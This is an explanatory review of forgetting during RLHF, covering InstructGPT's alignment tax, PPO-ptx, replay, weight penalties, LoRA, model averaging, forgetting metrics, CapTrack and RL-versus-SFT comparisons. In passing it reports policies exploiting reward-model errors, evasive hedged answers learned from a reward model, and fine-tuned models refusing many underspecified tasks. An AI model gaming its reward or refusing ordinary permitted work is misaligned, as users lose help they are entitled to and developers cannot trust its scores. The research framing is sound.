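# Preventing forgetting in RLHF: adapting methods from supervised fine-tuning of language models

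## What are forgetting, RLHF and the standard remedies?

Forgetting happens when later training damages an ability that a model already had. Older papers call it catastrophic forgetting, because a network's performance on one task could collapse once it learned another. Developers train language models in stages, and each later stage risks causing forgetting. A long first stage teaches the model to predict text, and shorter stages then teach it to follow instructions, give answers people prefer, or work through problems step by step. Most of these stages adjust the same weights, the billions of numbers that store what the model learned earlier.

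Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the later stages of training. Developers train a second model on human comparisons between answers, then train the language model to score well on it. Most remedies for forgetting were designed for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate fixed example responses, and it is not obvious that they carry over to RLHF.

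### Gains and losses in a single run

In a simple example from *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, Bansal and Sanghavi (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-1B on MetaMathQA, a set of about 400,000 maths questions with answers. OLMo-1B is a small open model whose original training included almost no mathematics. Scores are in per cent.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 1.59 | 29.49 | +27.90 |
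| Commonsense reasoning (mean of eight tests) | 50.35 | 40.89 | −9.46 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed hard tasks) | 25.56 | 11.49 | −14.07 |
| MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) | 24.36 | 23.06 | −1.30 |
| AGIEval (human admission and qualification exams) | 17.73 | 18.77 | +1.04 |

The model improved at school maths but lost a good part of its commonsense reasoning and more than half its score on BIG-Bench Hard. The MMLU row can't show forgetting, because OLMo-1B was already at chance before fine-tuning, which is about 25% on a test with four options per question. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, found a real loss on the same test in a larger model. Their version of Llama-2-7B scored 40.53 on MMLU after general instruction tuning, then fell to 23.31, about chance, after further tuning on a text-simplification dataset.

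Average scores can hide losses too. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training. It may have kept the same 60, or it may have lost 15 and gained 15 others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compare answers question by question. They define forgetting as the share of questions that the model got right before training and wrong after, and count the opposite changes separately as "backward transfer". They do this because learning one fact, such as a president's name, does not make up for losing another.

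They caution that when a model answers wrongly, the knowledge may still be in its weights even though the usual prompt no longer draws it out. For instance, models given extra training on code sometimes answered a simple factual question and then continued into program code, which made the answer hard to extract.

### From pretraining to RLHF

Below, x is a prompt, y is a response, and π is the policy. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

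Pretraining minimises the average of −log p(text) over a very large body of text. SFT uses almost the same loss, restricted to the response:

SFT loss = average over example pairs (x, y) of −log π(y | x)

This is the cross-entropy loss. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so the loss pushes the model to reproduce each next token of the example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, with responses written by hired labelers, to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF.

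Next comes the reward model. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking yields pairs of a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l. Ouyang and colleagues took the model after SFT, removed the final layer that produces word probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single score r(x, y) with the loss

reward-model loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

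averaged over pairs. Behind it stands the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the chance that a person prefers one response is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Only the difference enters the loss, so the scores have no natural zero.

In the last stage the policy generates its own responses, and the reward model scores them. The objective to maximise is

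average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π(· | x) || π_ref(· | x))

where the average runs over training prompts and over responses sampled from π. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model after SFT, and β sets how heavily the KL penalty weighs. Ouyang and colleagues introduced the penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model, that is, from finding responses that score well without being better. Retaining old abilities was a separate problem for them, and scores on several public benchmarks fell in spite of the penalty, a cost they called an "alignment tax".

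KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the order of the two matters:

KL(p || q) = average over y drawn from p of log(p(y) / q(y))

Forward KL averages over a fixed distribution, either a target or the starting model, while reverse KL averages over the model being trained. The RLHF penalty is therefore a reverse KL, and the SFT loss equals the forward KL from the example data to the model being trained, plus a constant. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) bases its theory of forgetting on these two objectives.

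A small example shows why the direction of the KL divergence matters. Suppose the starting model gives two good answers with probability 0.5 each, and training shifts this to 0.99 and 0.01. The forward KL, KL(start || new), is 1.61, and the reverse KL, KL(new || start), is 0.64. As the second answer's probability falls to zero, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL approaches log 2, about 0.69. The usual RLHF penalty is the reverse KL, so it only modestly penalizes dropping an old answer altogether, and it applies only on the training prompts.

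Developers have several ways to optimise against preferences:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of responses that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The size of that surprise is the "advantage". PPO multiplies it by the ratio between the response's probability under the current policy and under the slightly older policy that generated it, and clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1, so that no single update moves the policy far.
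- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and takes each one's advantage to be its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The rest works much as in PPO.
- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has the policy generate candidates, keeps those that the reward model scores highest, and runs ordinary SFT on them.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. It trains the policy on the comparison pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss above, putting β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) in the place of r(x, y).

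PPO uses the most memory of these because it needs four models loaded: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a critic (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, chapter on algorithms). The critic predicts the reward still to come at each token, and this prediction is the baseline for judging whether a result is better than expected. GRPO drops the critic, but with human preferences it still needs something to score the responses. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) says that GRPO also avoids the reward model, which is true only where a rule supplies the reward.

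Rules of that kind now supply much of the reward. These verifiable rewards come from a programmatic check, such as whether a final answer is correct, rather than from a learned reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the open Tülu 3 recipe as SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and then a short run with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1 mixed both kinds of reward. Lambert notes that KL penalties became less common as training moved towards verifiable rewards, and that many such runs omit them. A run with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty optimises something rather different from the objective above, which matters when interpreting the evidence on forgetting.

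### Remedies built for supervised fine-tuning

Continual learning, the field that studies forgetting, developed around a setting that *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) describes as a sequence of tasks, each with its own data distribution and loss, where the model has access to only some or none of the earlier data. The remedies are easiest to understand with this setting in mind.

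Bansal and Sanghavi tested several of these remedies on the OLMo-1B run, so their results can be compared. Plain fine-tuning lowered the average of the four old-ability scores from 29.50 to 23.55 and brought the GSM8K score to 29.49. A good remedy should keep the old-ability average above 23.55 without lowering the GSM8K score much. Small differences between methods mean little, because the tests used one small model and one task, and each method's figures come from its best settings.

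**Replay** mixes old data into the new training:

loss = new-task loss + λ · loss on old examples

Replay needs old examples with their labels, or a substitute such as text from a generative model. Often nobody outside the original developer has the data, and *ChainLoRA* (2026) points out that privacy and licensing can rule out storing it. OLMo's pretraining data is public, so Bansal and Sanghavi could test replay on the original data. It did surprisingly badly, with an old-ability average of 24.73 and a GSM8K score of 15.09. They suspect that raw pretraining text is too noisy.

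**Weight penalties** leave the data alone and charge for movement away from the old weights θ_old. The plain version adds λ · Σ (θ_i − θ_old,i)² to the loss. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) weights each term by its importance:

penalty = (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

F_i is the Fisher information of weight i, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight changes the model's output probabilities. Estimating it requires data from the old task, so EWC can be used only when the old task is known. The plain version needs no such data and reached 27.28 with GSM8K at 28.43, which is a good trade-off. Its drawback is that the old weights must stay in memory alongside the new ones, and Bansal and Sanghavi could not run it for an 8-billion-parameter model on their hardware.

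**Distillation from the old model** penalises changes in behaviour and lets the weights go where they like:

loss = new-task loss + λ · KL(p_old(· | x) || p_new(· | x))

averaged over some set of prompts x. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats a KL term between the models' outputs as a particularly simple form of distillation, one that ignores the hidden layers. The old model supplies the targets, so old labels are unnecessary, but somebody has to choose the prompts, and the penalty protects little that the prompts do not touch.

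Distillation and replay are closely related. Bansal and Sanghavi write the forward KL between the old and new models as a constant plus the average of −log p_new(text) over text that the old model generates. Training the new model on that text therefore minimizes an estimate of the KL penalty. Bansal and Sanghavi generated texts from OLMo-1B with an empty prompt and added one for every two fine-tuning examples. The resulting model scored 28.24 on old abilities and 29.34 on GSM8K, the best result in their comparison.

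**Gradient projection** changes the update step. Orthogonal gradient descent, as *Merge before Forget* (2025) describes it, projects the new task's gradient onto a subspace that preserves the model's outputs on earlier tasks. In its basic form the update uses

g − Σ (g · v_i) v_i

in place of the gradient g, where the v_i are perpendicular unit directions along which a weight change would alter the old outputs. Finding those directions takes old examples again. They are also accurate only near the weights where somebody computed them, and a long run can leave that neighbourhood.

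**Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction, W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with a small shared inner dimension r, called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. LoRA uses no old data or knowledge of the old task. Restricting the change can reduce forgetting, but it can also hold back the new skill. At rank 256, LoRA kept old abilities at 28.18 but reached only 20.17 on GSM8K.

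**Model averaging** waits until training is over and then mixes the weights:

θ = α · θ_old + (1 − α) · θ_new

(Some papers apply α to the new model instead, so the convention needs checking each time.) The interpolated weights must form a working model, which is why merging methods generally start from models with a common ancestor. At α = 0.5, the OLMo average was 26.78 and GSM8K fell to 14.56. Li and colleagues got a better result on Llama-2-7B, where averaging raised the mean general score from 45.22 to 51.04, compared with 48.09 for replay and 51.92 before the extra training. But their comparison covers only general abilities, and because α = 1 restores the old model exactly, a retention score for averaging means little without the score on the new skill.

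### Which assumptions fail in RLHF

Unlike SFT, RLHF has no fixed labels. A prompt comes without a correct response, and the policy's own response is scored instead. Someone who wants to replay old data must therefore either add the old examples with their SFT loss, which is quite different from the RLHF objective, or have the policy answer the old prompts again and score the new answers with the reward model. Those scores may be unreliable if the reward model's training comparisons never covered such prompts.

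The data distribution also changes during training. The policy generates the responses it is trained on (on-policy data), so each update changes what the next batch contains. The reward model may not keep up with these changes. Ouyang and colleagues collected most of their comparisons on responses from supervised models, and only some on responses from policies already trained with PPO. They note that developers can keep repeating the cycle of collecting comparisons, training a new reward model and training a new policy. Each repeat replaces the loss function, which stays fixed throughout a task in the classical setting.

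The known old task is a weaker case, because SFT of large language models already lacked one. Nobody can list everything that pretraining taught the model, and the pretraining data is usually unavailable. RLHF has the same problem, but the reference policy remains available throughout training, so distillation can query it on any prompt.

LoRA and model averaging don't need labels or old data, so they apply to the policy unchanged. Averaging does need models with a common ancestor, which the models before and after RLHF have. But both methods were designed for a single network, and RLHF with PPO trains a reward model and a critic as well as the policy. In InstructGPT, the reward model began as a copy of the language model and the critic as a copy of the reward model, so either can lose abilities too.

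## What do language models lose during RLHF, and how is the loss measured?

Ouyang and colleagues recorded the losses from early RLHF in unusual detail in the InstructGPT project. They trained GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters with SFT and then with PPO against a learned reward model, and scored each version on public benchmarks. The table gives results for the largest size, with a few solved examples in each prompt. The PPO-ptx variant mixes pretraining text into the PPO stage.

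| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, some unanswerable) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic on a passage) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
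| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a passage supports a conclusion) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Plain PPO scored about 18 points lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 lower on translation, but almost 10 higher on RTE. The SFT column only approximates PPO's starting point, because the SFT model in the table trained for 16 epochs (passes over the data) on the labelers' demonstrations, while PPO started from a separate SFT model trained for two epochs with 10% pretraining data.

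### The InstructGPT repair

Ouyang and colleagues tried raising β, the weight of the KL penalty, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even with β as high as 2.0, a hundred times their usual value, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell a lot. The reference policy in these runs was the original GPT-3, so the failure wasn't simply due to keeping the policy close to a model that had already lost some ability. Using the SFT model as the reference gave similar results.

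The choice of prompts probably explains much of the loss. The penalty applies only on the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. Only 2.6% of the closely related prompts for the reward model were questions about a supplied text, and over 96% of the whole dataset was English. A policy can stay close to GPT-3 on prompts like these and still get worse at reading comprehension or French.

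PPO-ptx adds the missing text directly. It maximises

average of [r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ · average of log π(text)

The first average is the usual RLHF objective with the KL penalty written out, and the second is taken over text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The last term is the ordinary pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so PPO-ptx is a form of replay that keeps the original training objective. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. For each small batch, they computed the PPO gradient and then the pretraining gradient, and added the two before updating the weights.

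This required eight pretraining examples for every response the policy generated, which doubled the training time. With four per response, the loss on pretraining text often kept rising during the run. Thirty-two gave better human ratings in early tests but made training several times slower. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, any γ of 20 or more recovered the DROP and SQuADv2 scores. It also reduced reward slightly, but labelers' preferences barely changed.

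PPO-ptx did not recover all of the lost performance. The 175-billion-parameter model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP and translation, and also on SQuADv2 when the prompt contained no solved examples. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of the PPO-ptx run on the smallest model, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores started above GPT-3's and fell slightly below. Adding pretraining text also reversed some of RLHF's gains. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common myths, the smallest GPT-3 gave true answers 31% of the time. PPO raised that to 55%, but PPO-ptx reached only 30%. At 175 billion parameters, the drop was much smaller, from 76% with PPO to 71% with PPO-ptx.

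Lin and colleagues later measured a similar loss of abilities after RLHF, known as an alignment tax, and Meta found that abilities could disappear from one round of RLHF to the next.

### Four explanations for a lower score

A benchmark score can fall because the model lost an ability, because the usual prompt no longer elicits the ability, because the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward model, or because the model changed in a way its developers wanted. Only the first is forgetting in the strict sense. The four causes need different remedies, so it's worth testing which one lowered the score.

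An ability that seems lost may only be harder to elicit. One way to check is to give the old and new models the same help and see whether the gap closes. The easiest help to give is solved examples in the prompt. On DROP, the largest InstructGPT model trained with PPO-ptx was 12.3 points behind GPT-3 without examples but only 1.9 behind with them, so most of the apparent loss disappeared with better prompting. Plain PPO was still 7.5 points behind on DROP with examples, and 17.8 behind on SQuADv2, so its losses were harder to reverse by prompting.

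Harmon and colleagues found the same sensitivity in models with extra training on code. Forgetting looked large with a chat-style prompt and much smaller with solved examples. If a gap remains with better prompts, briefly fine-tuning both models on the old task is a stronger test. If the ability returns after very little training, it was probably still in the weights. A gap that remains even then is better evidence of real loss, though it can't prove that no prompt or training would recover the ability.

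When a policy exploits the reward model, by contrast, the reward keeps rising while people's opinion of the answers stalls or falls. Researchers can test for this by having people who didn't supply the training comparisons judge answers from checkpoints throughout the run. Ouyang and colleagues saw part of this pattern when they varied the penalty weight β in PPO-ptx. Human ratings were best when β was around 0.01 to 0.02. They were poor at 2, where the penalty left little room to improve, and also at zero, where no penalty limited how far the policy could change.

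However, human judges can make the same mistakes as the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues had told their labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspect that the reward model learned to score hedged answers higher. When they asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. A benchmark would mark such an answer wrong even if the model could have given the right one, and raters who like cautious answers wouldn't catch the problem. Questions with known answers are therefore a useful second check on human ratings.

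Evaluators can identify wanted changes only if they have decided what the model should do, preferably before training. For example, one version of TruthfulQA uses a prompt that tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. With this prompt, the 6-billion-parameter PPO model gave true answers 93% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 19% of the time, compared with 57% under the plain prompt. The model was mostly doing what the prompt asked, but this would look like a collapse to someone who counted only informative answers.

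Refusals need a similar comparison, between harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. If the model refuses more of the harmful requests only, that is the change safety training aims for. If it refuses more of both, it has become less useful, and a developer may reasonably count that as damage even though all its abilities are intact.

### Counting questions rather than averaging

Harmon and colleagues count forgetting (F) question by question, as right answers that turn wrong. Backward transfer (BT) is the reverse, wrong answers that turn right. The change in average accuracy is BT − F, so a benchmark score can stay steady while both numbers are large.

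On multiple-choice tests some of these switches are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there is then, on average, one lucky guess, so a model with accuracy a gets a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions right by luck. The forgetting to expect from chance alone is the share of lucky answers before training times the share of wrong answers after it:

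F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

They subtract this from F and replace any negative result with zero. The chance correction for BT comes to the same number.

Suppose the 100 questions in the earlier example have four options each, and a model answers 60 correctly both before and after training but loses 15 correct answers and gains 15 others. Before training, about 40/3 = 13.3 of its correct answers were lucky, which leaves 46.7 that weren't. Chance alone should turn 13.3 × 0.40 = 5.3 right answers into wrong ones. The corrected forgetting is therefore 15 − 5.3 = 9.7 questions, or about a fifth of the 46.7, although the model's average score didn't change.

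In Harmon and colleagues' own example, which also has four options, accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. They report a corrected value of about 6%, but their formula gives 8%, because the chance term to subtract is 0.20/3 × 0.30, or 2%.

The correction depends on rather strong assumptions. Models often guess in consistent ways, such as favouring one option, and if that pattern survives training, the formula subtracts more random switches than actually occur. Harmon and colleagues also sampled answers with some randomness, so a model can switch on questions that it answers correctly only some of the time. A useful control is to run the unchanged model twice and count how many answers change.

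They applied the measure to almost 30 pairs of models before and after training, on 12 public benchmarks.

| Training stage | Examples | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or maths | Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen2.5-Math | Low to moderate, higher for maths models | Small |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | Low to moderate, highest in culture and knowledge | Moderate, mainly in maths |
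| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Mostly low, moderate in knowledge, large in culture | Large in maths and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, LIMO | Low | Low |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker, OpenCodeReasoner | Mixed, high for OpenCodeReasoner | Mixed |

These results are milder than much of the continual-learning literature would suggest, and the striking losses in "culture" rest on only two tasks, on sports and film recommendations. Larger models generally forgot less. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model trained with GRPO, was a clear exception to the low forgetting after reasoning training. It did worse in many subjects, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Its lower scores may therefore reflect a failure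 to express knowledge more than a loss of it.

The evidence on RLHF is indirect because none of the rows isolates the effect of optimising a learned reward. The instruction-tuned models had both SFT and preference training, so comparing them with their base models can't separate the two effects. For the reasoning stages, Harmon and colleagues pooled SFT and reinforcement learning because the patterns looked similar.

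### Losses beyond right and wrong answers

Training can make a model worse to use without lowering its exam scores. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on legal data. Its knowledge (+0.4% on MMLU-Pro) and instruction following (+0.7%) barely changed, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

CapTrack is a set of tests for detecting changes of this kind. It combines 28 existing benchmarks, with about 19,300 test items, and sorts the results into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do with a good prompt, including knowledge, reasoning and work in other languages. WILL covers its default behaviour, such as when it refuses and how long its answers are. HOW covers execution, such as keeping to a required format, using tools or remembering earlier turns of a conversation. Each result is a percentage change from the same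 model before the new training. Language models act as judges for 14 of the 52 metrics. When Thede and colleagues compared ten judges, the measured changes typically varied by about 1.1 percentage points.

They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 4 and 80 billion parameters. All had already had instruction training. Thede and colleagues then gave them one pass over legal or medical data, using SFT on 60,000 examples, DPO on 126,000 preference pairs, or SFT followed by DPO. These are some of the changes after SFT on the legal data, averaged over the models in each family:

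| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Coverage of the relevant points in an answer | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

The damage to knowledge and skills was smaller, at 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma. Performance across languages fell by as much as 29.4% after SFT and by about 9% after DPO. When both methods used the same settings and the same amount and mix of data, the average loss was 12.66% for SFT and 2.71% for DPO. Running DPO after SFT also reversed some losses, reducing the fall in Llama's instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. Thede and colleagues also ran GRPO on the medium-sized models with legal data. Its average loss was similar to DPO's, although some models lost more in the HOW group.

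Thede and colleagues define forgetting as any systematic change that harms abilities, behaviour or execution, not just the loss of an ability, so whether some of these changes count as forgetting depends on what the developer wanted. A lawyer may be happy with shorter answers and fewer bullet points. The changes in refusals are harder to defend. After DPO, Llama's measure of refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%, reversing a change that earlier safety training had deliberately made. After SFT, Gemma's measure of responding to underspecified tasks fell by 54.9%, as the models increasingly refused. An average refusal rate could hide both problems, because one lowers refusals and the other raises them.

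Thede and colleagues also tested remedies. Replacing the legal training data with general data gave mixed results, while LoRA and merging with the original model reduced forgetting but also reduced the gains on legal tasks. The DPO results are more relevant to RLHF than the SFT results because DPO learns from preferences. But DPO uses no separate reward model and no on-policy data, so CapTrack's finding of low forgetting under DPO doesn't establish that forgetting is also low under PPO.

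### Narrower responses

Some losses appear only when many responses to the same prompt are compared. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained on preferences, including Llama 2 Chat. They first measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability a model assigns to each token of a text. Lower perplexity is better. The preference-trained models had higher perplexity on all nine collections of text, which ranged from web pages and scientific papers to conversations with assistants.

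To check whether the old skill was merely hidden, Li, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on each collection. The preference-trained models still did worse. This is the stronger test for lost ability described above, and the result suggests that the damage isn't superficial, though the researchers claim only that recovery is not trivial.

Li, Shi and colleagues then generated 100 responses to each of 80 short prompts. The responses from preference-trained models repeated long stretches word for word. On average, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in about 60% of the responses, and about a quarter shared a sequence of 25 words (strictly, tokens). The base models' responses overlapped much less, even after the researchers restricted those models' random sampling to make the overall variety of phrases similar. While generating, the preference-trained models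 gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models.

They suggest that this narrowing helps a model plan a long answer, because the model can predict its own later sentences and the repeated passages act as an outline. If so, some loss of variety may help make an assistant coherent, and developers would have to decide how much they want. For a model that writes fiction or simulates different people, the loss would be a drawback.

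The comparison is between the base model and the finished assistant, so SFT may have caused part of the change. The InstructGPT scores are consistent with this. Ouyang and colleagues gave models pairs of nearly identical sentences that differed in, for example, a pronoun, and measured the entropy of the choice between them. A value of 1 means no preference, and lower values mean more certainty. On Winogender, one such test, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.735, SFT 0.503, PPO 0.618 and PPO-ptx 0.737. The SFT model was the most certain, perhaps because it was trained for 16 epochs on a small dataset. Mixing pretraining text into PPO, as PPO-ptx does, kept the entropy at GPT-3's level. These scores can't show whether calibration suffered, because calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and the pairs have no correct answer.

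## Why does reinforcement learning often forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

A model that learns a new task through reinforcement learning (RL) usually keeps more of its old abilities than one that learns it through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Several groups reported this pattern in 2025 and 2026. In CapTrack, for example, the RL method GRPO damaged old abilities less than SFT did. Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments with verifiable rewards.

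### Comparisons at equal new-task accuracy

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. SFT and RL used the same prompts. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the maths solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. For RL, they used GRPO without a KL penalty and gave a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise.

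They trained dozens of models with different settings and scored each on the new task and on six older benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. For each method, they then identified the runs with the best trade-offs, where no other run learned more without also forgetting more. As new-task accuracy rose, the old scores stayed almost flat with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply in maths, where even small gains came with large losses. On chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some old ability at moderate new-task accuracy but lost it quickly near the highest accuracy. A robot-control model trained to pick up a can showed a similar gap between RL and SFT when tested on drawers. Model size didn't help SFT much, since Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters faced the same trade-off on chemistry.

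Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned one of three tasks: following checkable instructions (IFEval), answering MMLU questions, or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers then measured the average drop on the other two tasks, a maths benchmark and two safety tests. A larger Llama model wrote the SFT examples, again filtered for correctness. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points:

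| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

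A negative drop is an improvement. SFT learned more than GRPO on IFEval, so the IFEval rows don't compare equal amounts of learning. But on Countdown, GRPO learned far more and lost nothing measurable. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat ability. After Countdown training, it won 42.0% with GRPO and none with SFT. The SFT model may have fallen to zero partly because it treated every request as a puzzle, which would be more a failure to elicit the old ability than a loss of it.

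Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on a longer sequence of seven visual question-answering tasks. With SFT, final scores averaged 10.4 points below each task's best earlier score, compared with 2.3 points with GRPO. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 47.5 to 30.6 with SFT and rose to 48.3 with GRPO.

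However, GRPO also learned some tasks much less well than SFT. On questions about pathology images, SFT raised the score from 21.8 to 62.2, while GRPO raised it to 41.3. The SFT runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, and Lai and colleagues report only one run of each kind. Their results support the general pattern, but they can't show how large the gap in forgetting would be if both methods had learned the tasks equally well.

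*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a smaller piece of evidence. It found a negligible loss of instruction following in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen reasoning models after further RL.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure this as

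average over new-task prompts x of KL(π_0(· | x) || π(· | x))

where π_0 is the starting model and π the trained one. Developers can compute this forward KL without any old data.

To test the idea over many complete runs, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network receives a picture of a handwritten digit and outputs a digit as its label, which is correct if both are even or both are odd. For a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, then continued on digits alone and measured the loss on clothing. One SFT version labelled all even digits 0 and all odd digits 1, and another split each group's labels between two digits. RL rewarded any correct label.

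When forgetting was plotted against the forward KL, results from all the methods fell on one curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The same kind of fit gave an R² of 0.71 for the language models, and Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the lower value to noisier estimates. Chen and colleagues found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across their runs.

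Other measures did worse in the toy task:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weight change, summed absolute values | 0.34 |

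The Fisher-weighted measure is close to what EWC penalises, so its weak result is a reason to doubt methods that protect individual weights. Shenfeld and colleagues also reject the idea that RL forgets less because its updates are sparse, since the sparsity in their runs came from rounding in 16-bit arithmetic.

To test whether the KL divergence itself affects forgetting or only correlates with it, the researchers designed an SFT dataset to keep it small. For each image, they found the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the starting network's own, and drew the training labels from it. This "oracle" SFT caused less forgetting than RL. They also used SFT to train a network on the outputs of an RL-trained one, and it matched the RL network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. At least in this toy task, SFT causes little forgetting when its examples are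 close to what the model would already have answered.

### A theorem about the nearest correct policy

In these experiments, the model trained with RL stayed close to the starting model even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with a theorem about policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO. The theorem assumes a reward of 0 or 1 and treats training as two repeated steps.

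The first step samples answers from the current policy π_t and discards the wrong ones. If S is the set of correct answers, the remaining answers follow the distribution

q_t(y) = π_t(y) / π_t(S) for y in S, and 0 otherwise

No other distribution that is always correct lies closer to π_t in reverse KL. To see this, take any distribution q that gives only correct answers. Then

KL(q || π_t) = KL(q || q_t) − log π_t(S)

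The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest, at zero, when q equals q_t.

The second step fits the policy to q_t by minimising KL(q_t || π). A policy-gradient update moves in this direction, because with a 0-or-1 reward its expected gradient is proportional to the SFT gradient on the correct samples. Repeating the two steps leads to the policy that minimises KL(π || π_0) among the perfectly correct policies the model can represent.

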